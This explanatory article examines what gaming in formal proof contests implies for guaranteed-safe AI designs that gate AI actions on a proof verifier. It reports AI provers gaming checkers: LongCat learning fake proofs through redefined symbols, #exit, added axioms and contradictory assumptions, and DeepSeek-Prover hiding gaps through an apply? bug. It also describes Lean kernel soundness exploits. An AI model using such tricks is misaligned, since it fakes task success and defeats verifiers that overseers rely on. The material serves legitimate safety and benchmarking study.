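# What gaming in proof contests implies for guaranteed-safe AI

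## What are proof contests and guaranteed-safe AI?

A proof contest is a competition, benchmark or training task in which a program decides the score by accepting or rejecting formal proofs. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling powerful AI systems, in which the AI may act only when a program called the verifier accepts evidence that the action meets a written safety requirement. The strongest form of that evidence is a formal proof. Contests have produced public scores for years, and AI provers have sometimes scored points without proving what the organizers intended. The more ambitious guaranteed-safe designs have not been built, so contests are a rare source of evidence on what happens when a proof checker decides whether an AI system's output is rewarded.

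The developers of Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs, already treat the two cases alike. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, reserves the strictest checking procedure for high-risk situations, such as high-reward proof competitions and unaligned AI.

### A statement, a proof and a kernel

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks the proofs by machine. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the main ones in this field. The following complete Lean theorem adapts one with which Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, introduce the language to control engineers:

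```
theorem gap_positive (x : ℝ) (h : x < 1) : 0 < 1 - x := by linarith
```

The theorem is that for every real number x, if x is less than 1, then 1 − x is greater than 0. Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces a number x and an assumption labelled h, and the claim comes after the last colon. The proof comes after `:=` and is a single command here, `linarith`, which runs a search procedure for linear inequalities. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, much as 3 is an expression of the type "natural number", so checking a proof means checking that an expression has the right type. `linarith` builds the expression, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

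Users of a proof assistant don't have to trust automation such as `linarith`, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) makes this point about proof assistants in general, and it also applies to proofs written by an AI. But the kernel can't detect a wrong definition. In an example from the same paper, if the definition of integer multiplication does not represent integer multiplication, the kernel will still accept theorems about it, but they will be true of some other operation. Even correct definitions can surprise a reader. Mejari and colleagues warn that Lean defines division for every pair of real numbers and sets y/0 equal to 0, so a formal statement that contains a fraction may mean something a mathematician would not expect.

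Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which closes any claim without a proof and shows up in the list of axioms that the theorem depends on. Contest organizers set a problem by writing a statement followed by `sorry`, which entrants must replace with a proof.

### How contests keep score

The most familiar kind of contest is the theorem-proving benchmark, a fixed list of such questions. For *PutnamBench*, Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) translated 640 problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics examination for North American undergraduates, into Lean and Isabelle by hand, and 412 of them into Coq as well. Translating from informal to formal language is called formalization. It took about 25 minutes per problem on average, and a second person took about ten more to check the result. A prover, an AI system that writes formal proofs, gets n attempts per problem and solves the problem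 if the proof assistant accepts any of them. This measure is usually called pass@n.

GPT-4 solved one of the 640 Lean problems in 2024, with ten attempts per problem. By August 2026, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the company's prover had solved all 672 problems of the enlarged benchmark, at an average cost of about $74 each. It called the Lean checker 2,538 times per problem on average, and 37,061 times for one of them. A modern prover thus calls the checker thousands of times before anyone counts its answer, which gives it many chances to find out what the checker will accept.

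The program that decides a contest does more than run a kernel. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a current benchmark of hard Lean problems, uses a tool called comparator. The organizers write a trusted challenge file containing the statements, and the contestant submits a solution file with the same statements and their proofs. Comparator checks that the statements in the two files match exactly, including the definitions they use, that every kernel in its configuration accepts the proofs, and that the proofs use only permitted axioms. The sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permits the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. A solution must be correct and pass, and the organizers give no credit for readable code. lean-eval ranks provers by the number of problems solved; in November 2026 Axiom Prover led with 264.

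Competitions between verification tools instead test whether a tool can tell if a program has a given property. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the largest of them, whose latest edition set 36,402 tasks in C alone. A tool receives a program and a property, such as that no operation on signed integers overflows, and answers True or False. In most categories it must also supply a witness, a file that lets a second program, the validator, confirm the answer. A correct True earns 2 points and a correct False earns 1. A false alarm loses 16 points, and a wrong True loses 32, which cancels the points from sixteen correct ones.

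Penalties like these depend on the organizers knowing the right answer, but in the parallel competition for neural networks they mostly don't know it. That competition gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). When tools disagree, the organizers accept a report of a violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. A tool that wrongly declares a network safe therefore loses points only if a competitor finds an input that proves it wrong.

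Reinforcement learning can also be a proof contest. A prover makes many attempts, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a loop of this kind to build the provers that its own safety scheme needs. One model translates informal mathematics into formal statements, another tries to prove them, and both learn from the proofs that the checker accepts. A mistake in this loop's checker would shape the provers that later write safety certificates, whereas a mistake in a benchmark's checker only puts a wrong number on a leaderboard.

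### The definition of guaranteed-safe AI

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and fourteen others, argues that testing is not enough because tests can find failures but cannot rule them out. It notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day. The paper says developers should have to give a quantitative argument that their systems are safe, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

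Their Definition 3.1 applies to an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its environment; a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier. The definition also sets three criteria.

1. The specification expresses society's criteria for risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
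2. The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. A proof certificate qualifies, and so does a bound on the probability of failure or a guarantee that holds only in the limit of unlimited computation. (The paper grades verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10.)
3. The world model covers every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification. Where feasible it over-approximates them, which means that it allows for everything that can happen and usually for more.

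An appendix formalizes this. A policy π assigns probabilities to actions after each history of observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some unknowns can't be given a single probability. The specification assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in a permissible range.

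Here the verifier examines a whole policy. The paper also allows a verifier to examine single outputs, and it says a core feature of the approach is that no output reaches the world until the verifier has approved it. A barrier that works this way is a gatekeeper, the version that most resembles a proof contest.

### A power grid as an example

Dalrymple and colleagues name power grids among the critical infrastructure that such systems could secure. Suppose an AI proposes control settings for a grid. The operators have to keep the alternating current close to a fixed frequency, which is 50 hertz in Europe. Let xₖ be the deviation from that frequency at time step k. A real proposal would contain thousands of numbers, but one is enough to show the mechanism. Let a be the fraction of a deviation that remains one step later under the proposed settings.

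The world model W is then the equation xₖ₊₁ = a·xₖ. The safety specification φ requires that a deviation that starts within r hertz stays within r hertz, so |xₖ| ≤ r for every k. The certificate c is a formal proof that the proposed a meets this requirement. Mejari and colleagues prove this theorem in Lean for every a with |a| ≤ 1, though they were not considering a grid. Their proof is by induction. The first deviation is within the limit by assumption, and if |xₖ| ≤ r, then |xₖ₊₁| = |a|·|xₖ| ≤ |xₖ| ≤ r.

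Suppose the AI proposes a = 0.9 and attaches the proof. The verifier checks the proof and accepts it, and the gatekeeper passes the settings to the control equipment. If the AI had proposed a = 1.2 instead, deviations would grow by a fifth at every step, so the claim would be false. A verifier that never accepts a proof of a false claim would reject any proof the AI attached. Something must still run the grid after a rejection, and switching off a controller in mid-use may itself be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system into a safe state.

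The model so far omits sudden changes in customer demand. Suppose these can shift the frequency by up to d hertz per step, so that the real grid follows xₖ₊₁ = a·xₖ + wₖ with |wₖ| ≤ d. Take r = 0.2 and d = 0.05. Under the accepted setting a = 0.9, a deviation of 0.2 hertz can become 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.23 hertz, which is outside the limit even though the proof was correct. A model that includes wₖ leads to a stricter condition, |a|·r + d ≤ r, or |a| ≤ 1 − d/r = 0.75, and a verifier using that model would have rejected 0.9. Over-approximation is meant to rule out such settings, but it also makes the gatekeeper reject settings that would have done no harm on most days.

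### The proposals behind the name

The 2024 paper gathers existing work and lists seven central examples. Christian Szegedy (2020) proposed training a strong reasoning system by having it formalize the mathematical literature. Jeannette Wing (2021) wrote on trustworthy AI, Sanjit Seshia and colleagues (2022) set out principles for extending formal verification to systems that learn, and Stuart Russell (2022) argued for provably beneficial AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro followed in 2023. The two examples from 2024 are Dalrymple's own programme at the British research agency ARIA and Yoshua Bengio's plan to learn a distribution over world models instead of a single one.

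Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go furthest. They envisage hardware that will not run a program unless the program carries a proof that it complies with a specification. This extends a 1990s idea called proof-carrying code. Their main argument is that proofs may be very hard to find but are easy to check. A verifier for the proof language Metamath, for example, takes about 300 lines of Python. People can therefore demand safety proofs from an AI they neither understand nor trust. However intelligent the system becomes, they write, "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood". This is a strong argument about checking proofs, but it does not cover the mishap with a = 0.9, where the AI proved something true about the wrong equation.

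### The two side by side

A contest accepts a proof p of a statement S if Check(S, p) = 1. A gatekeeper accepts an output a with a certificate c if V(W, φ, a, c) = 1. The parts correspond closely:

| | Proof contest | Gatekeeper for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The organizers write S | Engineers write W and φ; the AI supplies a |
| Evidence | Proof p | Certificate c |
| Deciding program | Checker | Verifier |
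| Result of acceptance | A point or a reward | New settings on a working grid |
| Remedy for a wrong acceptance | Withdraw the point | Perhaps none |

With a gatekeeper, the AI writes part of the claim as well as the evidence, because the claim is about the AI's own proposal. Some contests also have the prover supply part of the claim. About 60 per cent of Putnam problems ask for an answer, such as a number or a set of functions. Tsoukalas and colleagues keep this answer separate from the theorem, so that a prover can be required to find it before proving it correct.

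Acceptance gives people what they wanted under four conditions.

1. **The statement matches the intent.** Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the intended statement, as the Lean Language Reference puts it. While working through PutnamBench, Aleph identified 28 formal statements that did not match the English problem. Logical Intelligence checked the corrections by hand and the benchmark adopted all of them. That is about 4 per cent of the problems, in a benchmark whose makers had a second person check each of the original formalizations. For the grid, the question is whether the operators would accept everything that φ permits.
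2. **The checker is sound.** It never accepts a proof of something that does not follow from the stated assumptions. This has to hold for the whole checker, including the scripts around the kernel.
3. **The model covers the world.** Whatever the real grid can do under the setting a, W allows for it.
4. **The thing deployed is the thing proved.** A proof about a program requires trust in the kernel only, but carrying the result over to the compiled program brings in the compiler, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains. The compiler then joins the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to mean what it appears to mean. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) draws the same boundary between what Lean checks and the declared assumptions that link a model to a deployed system. On the grid, the number that reaches the generators has to be the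 number that the verifier saw.

A little notation shows how the conditions fit together. Let R(a) be the set of all courses of events that can really follow when the grid runs on a, let M(a) be the set that the model W allows, and let G be the set that the operators would accept. Read φ as the set of courses that it permits. If the verifier is sound, its acceptance means that M(a) ⊆ φ. If the model covers the world, R(a) ⊆ M(a). If the specification matches the intent, φ ⊆ G. Together these give

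R(a) ⊆ M(a) ⊆ φ ⊆ G,

and the fourth condition ensures that the grid runs on a and not on some other setting. Should one inclusion fail, things may still go well, but the certificate is no longer the reason.

For a contest in pure mathematics, the chain is shorter. Acceptance and soundness make S a theorem, and if S matches the informal problem, the problem is solved. The third condition has no counterpart, because a theorem about prime numbers doesn't describe a physical system, such as a power grid, whose details its definitions might omit. Competitions between software verifiers fall in between. Their tools reason about programs that run on actual machines, so they need a formal account of the programming language. Beyer and Strejček call clear formal semantics "painfully missing" for C and Java, so a tool that proves a C program correct already relies on a small world model of its own.

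## How do AI provers score without proving what was meant?

A contest can give points for problems the entrant hasn't solved, even when the kernel works correctly. The organizers' formal statement may not match the problem they had in mind, the entrant may change the rest of the file so that familiar symbols get new meanings, or the scoring script may count an unfinished proof as finished. Kernels have had bugs too, but none of the cases below depended on a kernel bug.

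### Statements that don't match the problem

Developers of AI provers often report results on miniF2F, a set of 488 problems from textbooks and mathematics competitions. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared its formal statements with the English originals and found discrepancies in more than half of the problems. Many of the formal versions were easier. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem from the 1981 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) that defines a function f by three rules and asks for the value of f(4, 1981). The formal version required only a proof of the rule that leads from each value f(4, y) to the next. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1962 IMO problem that asks for every real number satisfying an inequality. The formal version required a proof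 that any solution lies in a particular interval, but not that every number in the interval is a solution.

A prover that solves such a problem has proved exactly what the organizers set, so it hasn't cheated, but its score is still too high. Ospanov and colleagues picked out 45 test problems whose formal versions were too simple and restored the missing difficulty. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 42 of them before the correction and 36 after. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an older model, solved 26 of a similar group of 36 validation problems before the correction and 7 after.

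Other errors make a statement false. One miniF2F problem involves the cube root of a real number r, which the formal version writes as r to the power 1/3. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines such powers using complex numbers, which makes the cube root of −8 equal 1 instead of −2. Ospanov and colleagues used a negative r to prove in Lean that the statement was false. They found 16 unprovable statements in all. No prover can solve these, so they lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements from four benchmarks and tested two small provers on them. Neither prover had solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and the total score doesn't show which kind has the larger effect.

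Contradictory assumptions also make a problem too easy, because everything follows from a contradiction. One problem in an early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, involved an infinite repeating word whose smallest period is N. The formal version assumed that no number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and every word matches itself after a shift of 0 places. No word satisfies the assumption, so a prover could derive the conclusion without any combinatorics. A later version of CombiBench corrected the error.

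When an open problem is formalized incorrectly, a proof of the formal version can look like a discovery. Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the formal version of Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until the proof appeared. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a gap in a formal version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous open problem in topology. The formal version left out the Hausdorff condition, which requires that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. The statement is false without that condition, and it now has a counterexample in Lean, but the counterexample has no bearing on the real conjecture.

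Program specifications have the same problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that AI provers exposed 17 faulty entries in CLEVER and 6 in VERINA, two benchmarks for programs with formal correctness proofs. Of the 23 fixes, nine corrected wrong logic in the specification, five added missing preconditions, three corrected boundary errors, and six repaired the program itself.

Careful human work reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 statements that experts wrote by hand and then reviewed. AI audits later found formalization mistakes in 11 of them. The paper also gives figures for Formal Conjectures, a public collection to which volunteers can propose corrections. The table shows both alongside the counts from Ospanov and colleagues for miniF2F, Liu and colleagues for FIMO, and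 Logical Intelligence for PutnamBench.

| Benchmark | Formal statements | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 672 | 28 |
| miniF2F | 488 | over 300 |
| FIMO (problems from IMO shortlists) | 149 | about 20 |
| Formal Conjectures | 3,604 | 511 |
| *Annals of Mathematics* theorems | 50 | 11 |

These figures don't measure the same thing. Liu and colleagues found only about 15 misaligned statements in miniF2F, but they treated separately the many formal statements that include the problem's answer. They rewrote almost 200 of the 244 test problems to remove it. The number of errors in a benchmark, a few or hundreds, therefore depends partly on whether giving away the answer counts as one.

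### Symbols with new meanings

Even a correct statement is no protection if the entrant can change what its symbols mean. Jason Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, a discussion among Lean users, gave a two-line example. Slightly adapted, it is:

```
local instance : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem one_plus_zero : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

In Lean, the plus sign stands for whatever operation the file or its libraries have registered as addition for that type of number. The first line registers multiplication as the addition of natural numbers, so 1 + 0 then means 1 × 0, which is 0. `rfl` proves equations whose two sides compute to the same value, so the kernel receives the true theorem that 1 × 0 = 0 and rightly accepts it. According to Rute, the file passes the ordinary build, a second kernel check with a tool called lean4checker, and the command that lists axioms. If a user asks Lean to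 display the theorem, it shows 1 + 0 = 0.

Entrants can score without redefining anything if the contest has them supply the answer as well as the proof. Suppose the task is to find all x with some property. A prover can define the answer as "the set of all x with that property", and the theorem then amounts to the claim that this set equals itself. Liu and colleagues often saw provers copy a problem's conditions in this way and had to check the results by hand to exclude such proofs. In their own system, one model finds the answer in ordinary language, and the prover receives a statement that already contains it. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* instead uses a benchmark whose problems either fix the answer in advance or ask for particular objects that meet stated conditions. The benchmark leaves out problems for which this would destroy the question.

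### The LongCat training run

In March 2026 the Chinese company Meituan published LongCat-Flash-Prover, a prover with 560 billion parameters. The paper *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) reports that the model learned to produce fake proofs during reinforcement learning.

An attempt earned the reward if Lean compiled the file and the theorem in the file matched the one in the task. The model could change everything else, because a prover may need to import libraries and prove helper lemmas. Around the 80th training step, the share of attempts that passed rose sharply. The team found that the model was exploiting its freedom to edit the code around the theorem.

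They sorted the tricks into nine patterns and illustrated them on a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. In the problem, S is a nonempty set of positive integers, and whenever n is in S, so is every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The task is to show that S contains all positive integers. One pattern applies Rute's trick to divisibility. A line above the theorem makes every number count as a divisor of every other, so S immediately contains every positive integer. In another, the model redefines a function that the statement uses, such as exponentiation. It can also add a contradictory assumption as a global variable, or an axiom from which anything follows. The crudest trick is `#exit`, a command that makes Lean ignore the rest of the file. Lean never checks a theorem placed below that line, though a text comparison will still find it.

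As a repair, the team wrote a program that converts Lean code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its parts, and compares the tree of the submission with that of the original problem. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. They then had both the gaming model and the repaired one write proofs for 1,024 training problems, and applied the checks one after another:

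| Proofs that pass | Gaming model (step 100) | Repaired model (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| The theorem also matches the task | 999 | 702 |
| The syntax tree also passes | 286 | 499 |
| Share of fakes among proofs that passed the old checks | 713 of 999 (71.4%) | 203 of 702 (28.9%) |

The gaming model passed the old checks on 98 per cent of the problems, against 69 per cent for the repaired model, but the repaired model had 213 more valid proofs under the new check. The tricks therefore seem to have replaced proofs that the gaming model could have found, presumably because a trick that works on almost every problem is easier to learn than mathematics.

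The repaired model's 28.9 per cent is still high. The surge had begun around step 80, so the team may have resumed from a model that had already learned some of the tricks, and 16 steps of training may not have been enough to remove them. "Fake" here means any proof that the syntax check rejected, so the count could include some unusual but harmless files and would miss any trick the check doesn't recognize.

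### Proofs with hidden gaps

Lean normally prints a warning when a theorem relies on `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished part of a proof, and scoring scripts often search the text for that word as well. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got past both safeguards with the command `apply?`. This command searches the library for a lemma that could finish the current step, and it leaves a `sorry` in the proof that doesn't appear in the text. Lean usually still prints the warning, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that version 4.9.0 had a bug. If the proof also contained a particular type error, Lean stopped before passing the theorem to the kernel and reported neither the error nor the gap.

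The model triggered this error with lemmas about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite sets. One of its fake proofs used them in a problem about a finite matrix of ones and minus ones, where they have no obvious purpose. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three such proofs among the model's claimed successes, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0.

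Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found many more. Their August 2026 paper is mainly about a tree search, which explores plans for a proof and uses Lean's verdicts to decide which plan to pursue. They compared it with whole-proof sampling, in which the model simply writes complete proofs. The ordinary checks required that a proof compile and that its text not contain `sorry`. The authors then added a command to every proof that compiled, asking Lean for the axioms on which the theorem depends. A hidden gap appears in this list as `sorryAx`, even if the word `sorry` is nowhere in the proof. These are the results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on 659 PutnamBench problems:

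| Method and attempts per problem | Accepted at first | Left after the audit | Hidden gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Whole proofs, 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

Between 31 and 44 per cent of the accepted proofs were therefore incomplete. Raising whole-proof sampling from 32 to 128 attempts increased the number of accepted proofs by five but the number of complete proofs by only one. Each row comes from a single run, and the paper doesn't attribute the larger numbers in the lower rows to the search method. The same audit found no gaps in accepted proofs by two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, or in those by DeepSeek's model on three other benchmarks.

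Sometimes the organizers create the loophole themselves. If a problem file declares the claim as an axiom, an entrant can cite the axiom as the proof. A statement that ends in `sorry` carries a similar risk, because Lean makes it available to cite as a fact. Ammanamanchi and colleagues built checkers that flagged 199 unsound axioms in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems. They advise organizers to use `proof_wanted`, a Lean keyword that records a statement without letting anyone cite it.

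### What the repairs catch

Organizers can guard against redefined symbols by fixing the statement in advance. They compile their own reference file, and the checker compares the compiled theorem in the submission with the compiled reference. Compilation replaces notation with the operations it stands for, so in Rute's example the reference would contain addition, the submission would contain multiplication, and the comparison would fail. In May 2025, Rute proposed that Lean's developers maintain such a tool and pointed to two prototypes that users had already written. Comparator, the tool behind lean-eval's leaderboard, now makes this comparison.

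The comparison can still fail. SafeVerify, one of the two prototypes, trusted every file that a submission imported. Mario Carneiro, who works on independent checkers for Lean, noted in the same discussion that an entrant could hide anything in an imported file. SafeVerify's author replied that his site accepted only single files. A fixed statement also doesn't help much when the entrant must supply a definition inside it, as with the self-referring answers above. And if the organizers' statement is wrong, the tool will still check every entry against it.

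A syntax-tree check can reject forbidden changes in the source code, such as `#exit`, new axioms and local redefinitions. But a fake proof like DeepSeek's is structurally sound. It states the right theorem and uses ordinary commands, and the gap arises only when Lean runs them. Organizers could ban `apply?`, but Rute worries that the next bug might be in a powerful general-purpose command such as `grind` or `aesop`. A person reading the proof could then hardly tell a trick from good automation.

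Listing the axioms exposes hidden gaps, invented assumptions and uses of `native_decide`, a command that makes a proof depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. It doesn't catch "1 + 0 = 0", which needs no suspicious axiom. It also can't work if Lean has silently dropped the theorem, so a checker must first make sure that the theorem exists. The listing command is ordinary software, and Rute cites two occasions on which it gave misleading results. Niels Voss, another participant in the discussion, warns that submitted code can change how the command behaves. Vamshi and Yang ran it inside the file they were auditing. That was good enough to find a known habit of a known model, but an adversary could tamper with the command. SafeVerify avoids this by rebuilding the compiled proof in a clean environment and listing the axioms there.

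Ammanamanchi and colleagues doubt that comparator, which pairs the fixed statement with an axiom check, catches faults like the `apply?` bug. That seems too pessimistic, since if a theorem were dropped, nothing would match the reference, and a gap would show up as a forbidden axiom. With all these checks in place, the main remaining weakness is the statement itself.

Organizers can look for wrong statements automatically, with mixed results. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran simple checkers over 13 overlapping versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. Only 398 came with machine-checked evidence of a defect, and half of those were the axioms in ProverBench. They also tried language models for subtler mismatches, and GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent of the known errors in a test set, but about three quarters of its alarms were false. A model can also be too lenient. In the study by Ospanov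 and colleagues, an automated judge approved about 97 per cent of one system's translations of miniF2F into Lean, while human experts approved 66 per cent.

Newer models are better auditors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find the 11 mistakes that expert review had missed. The models also found seven theorems that were false as printed because the original papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Nobody has reported another error since the dataset's release.

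Provers can also help catch faulty statements, but mostly ones that are false. Aristotle tries to prove both a claim and its negation, which is how it exposed faulty entries in CLEVER and VERINA. A disproof makes people look at the statement again. But if a statement is too weak, the prover proves it and the script awards the point, so nobody has a reason to go back to the original problem. Erdős's Problem 124 was an exception because the proof was so trivial that it gave people a reason to check. By October 2026, provers had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* statements. These proofs are good evidence that the 40 statements are true, but they can't show that any of them is as strong as the theorem in the journal.

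## How have proof checkers accepted false theorems?

In all the cases above, the kernel worked correctly. A kernel bug is more serious because it lets the kernel accept a theorem that doesn't follow from the axioms, and comparing statements or listing axioms won't reveal the error. During 2026, people working with AI models found several such bugs in Lean's kernel. Two separately written checkers accepted a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture, partly because of one of these bugs.

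### Small kernels and proofs of False

A proof assistant uses a small kernel to make the final check of each proof, so that bugs in its other parts, such as search procedures, do little harm. But the kernel's own mistakes go undetected unless the user runs a second checker.

People usually demonstrate a kernel bug with a proof of `False`. Lean defines `False` as a statement with no proof, and one accepted proof of it is enough to prove everything else. To see why a contradiction has this effect, suppose a claim A and its negation both have proofs. Since A is true, "A or B" is true for any B. Since A is also false, B must be true. B could be the equation 0 = 1, any problem in PutnamBench, or the claim that the grid setting a = 1.2 keeps every deviation within its limit. An entrant with a proof of `False` could solve a whole benchmark with the same few lines.

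Some proofs of False attack the program's memory rather than its logic. A January 2026 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, which records discussions among Lean users, describes code that slipped a malformed number into Lean. The number was neither greater than a certain other number nor less than or equal to it, and the code used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem. The axiom list showed only one standard axiom. Lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the proof, but comparator, which converts the compiled proof to text before checking it, did not. A participant thought the trick could in principle have won bounties on the site TheoremMarketplace. Reservoir's *Comparator* explains that just loading a compiled file from a sophisticated adversary is a risk.

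Proof assistants other than Lean also have this problem. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* counted 83 entries for proofs of False in Agda's bug tracker, nine of them still open. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel* that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and that for all he knows another will turn up tomorrow.

Lean users can guard against kernel bugs with an independent checker, which rechecks a finished proof without using the official kernel. Chris Bailey wrote one, nanoda, in Rust. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents another, lean4lean, as the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one, which is written in C++. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean so that people can also prove theorems about the checker itself.

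### The July bugs

On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to reject certain definitions that contained leftover variables. An attacker could exploit this only with a program that runs in the same process as the kernel. Lean files can contain such programs, called metaprograms, which run while Lean compiles the file. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, a malicious metaprogram already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug added no danger. The bug did not affect comparator, which runs its final check where the submitted code cannot interfere with it.

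On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even or, when it is odd, triple it and add 1. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted Kumar's disproof.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready within an hour and released version 4.32.2 the same day. They also published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as vulnerable.

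The bug concerned inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. Some of these types are nested inside others, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles nesting by generating an auxiliary type. If the surrounding type had a parameter that its definition never used, the parameter disappeared at this step, and the kernel never checked what the user had put there. An invalid expression in that position could lead to a proof of False. Typing such a definition into a Lean file would have produced an error, because the software that processes source text checks the parameter. A metaprogram can avoid that check by sending the definition straight to the kernel.

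Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression reads a field from a structure, a checker has to verify which structure the expression names, and nanoda did not. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and it was fixed a week before the report about Lean's kernel. Kumar's proof combined the two bugs. The part that the official kernel never inspected contained an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted before the fix.

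Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the two bugs were found so close together because models strong enough to find them had become available. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code.

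Comparator could not stop this proof by itself, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* acknowledges, because the flaw remains after the conversion to text. A current version of nanoda would have rejected the proof. But the sample configuration on Reservoir leaves nanoda off, so a contest that copied the sample relied only on the official kernel.

### More bugs in August and September

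The developers then searched the kernel for similar mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists three more soundness bugs, one of which could get past comparator unless a checker such as nanoda was also running. Later in August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found using the company's internal models.

One flaw was in how the kernel stored the results of its equality checks. The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal, but the check sometimes fails to recognize that they are. It may find that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal, so its result for a and c depended on which checks it had run before. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* explains that a crafted input could exploit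 this to give an inductive type a contradictory set of rules. An OpenAI agent then built two different exploits from this flaw.

In the next case, the kernel failed to recognize a proposition. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so the kernel must prevent users from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise, a user could extract 0 from one proof and 1 from another, and the equality of the proofs would give 0 = 1. When the kernel's test for propositions got stuck, it returned "not a proposition" instead of rejecting the input, which allowed users to extract the data.

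The last flaw was in the software the kernel runs on. Lean counts the references to each object in memory, and a 32-bit counter could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use the overflow to corrupt an object and prove False. The same release also stopped using old versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, because their bugs could make Lean's results unsound in rare cases. The trusted base of a small kernel therefore includes a memory manager and an arithmetic library, even if the kernel's own code is short enough to read.

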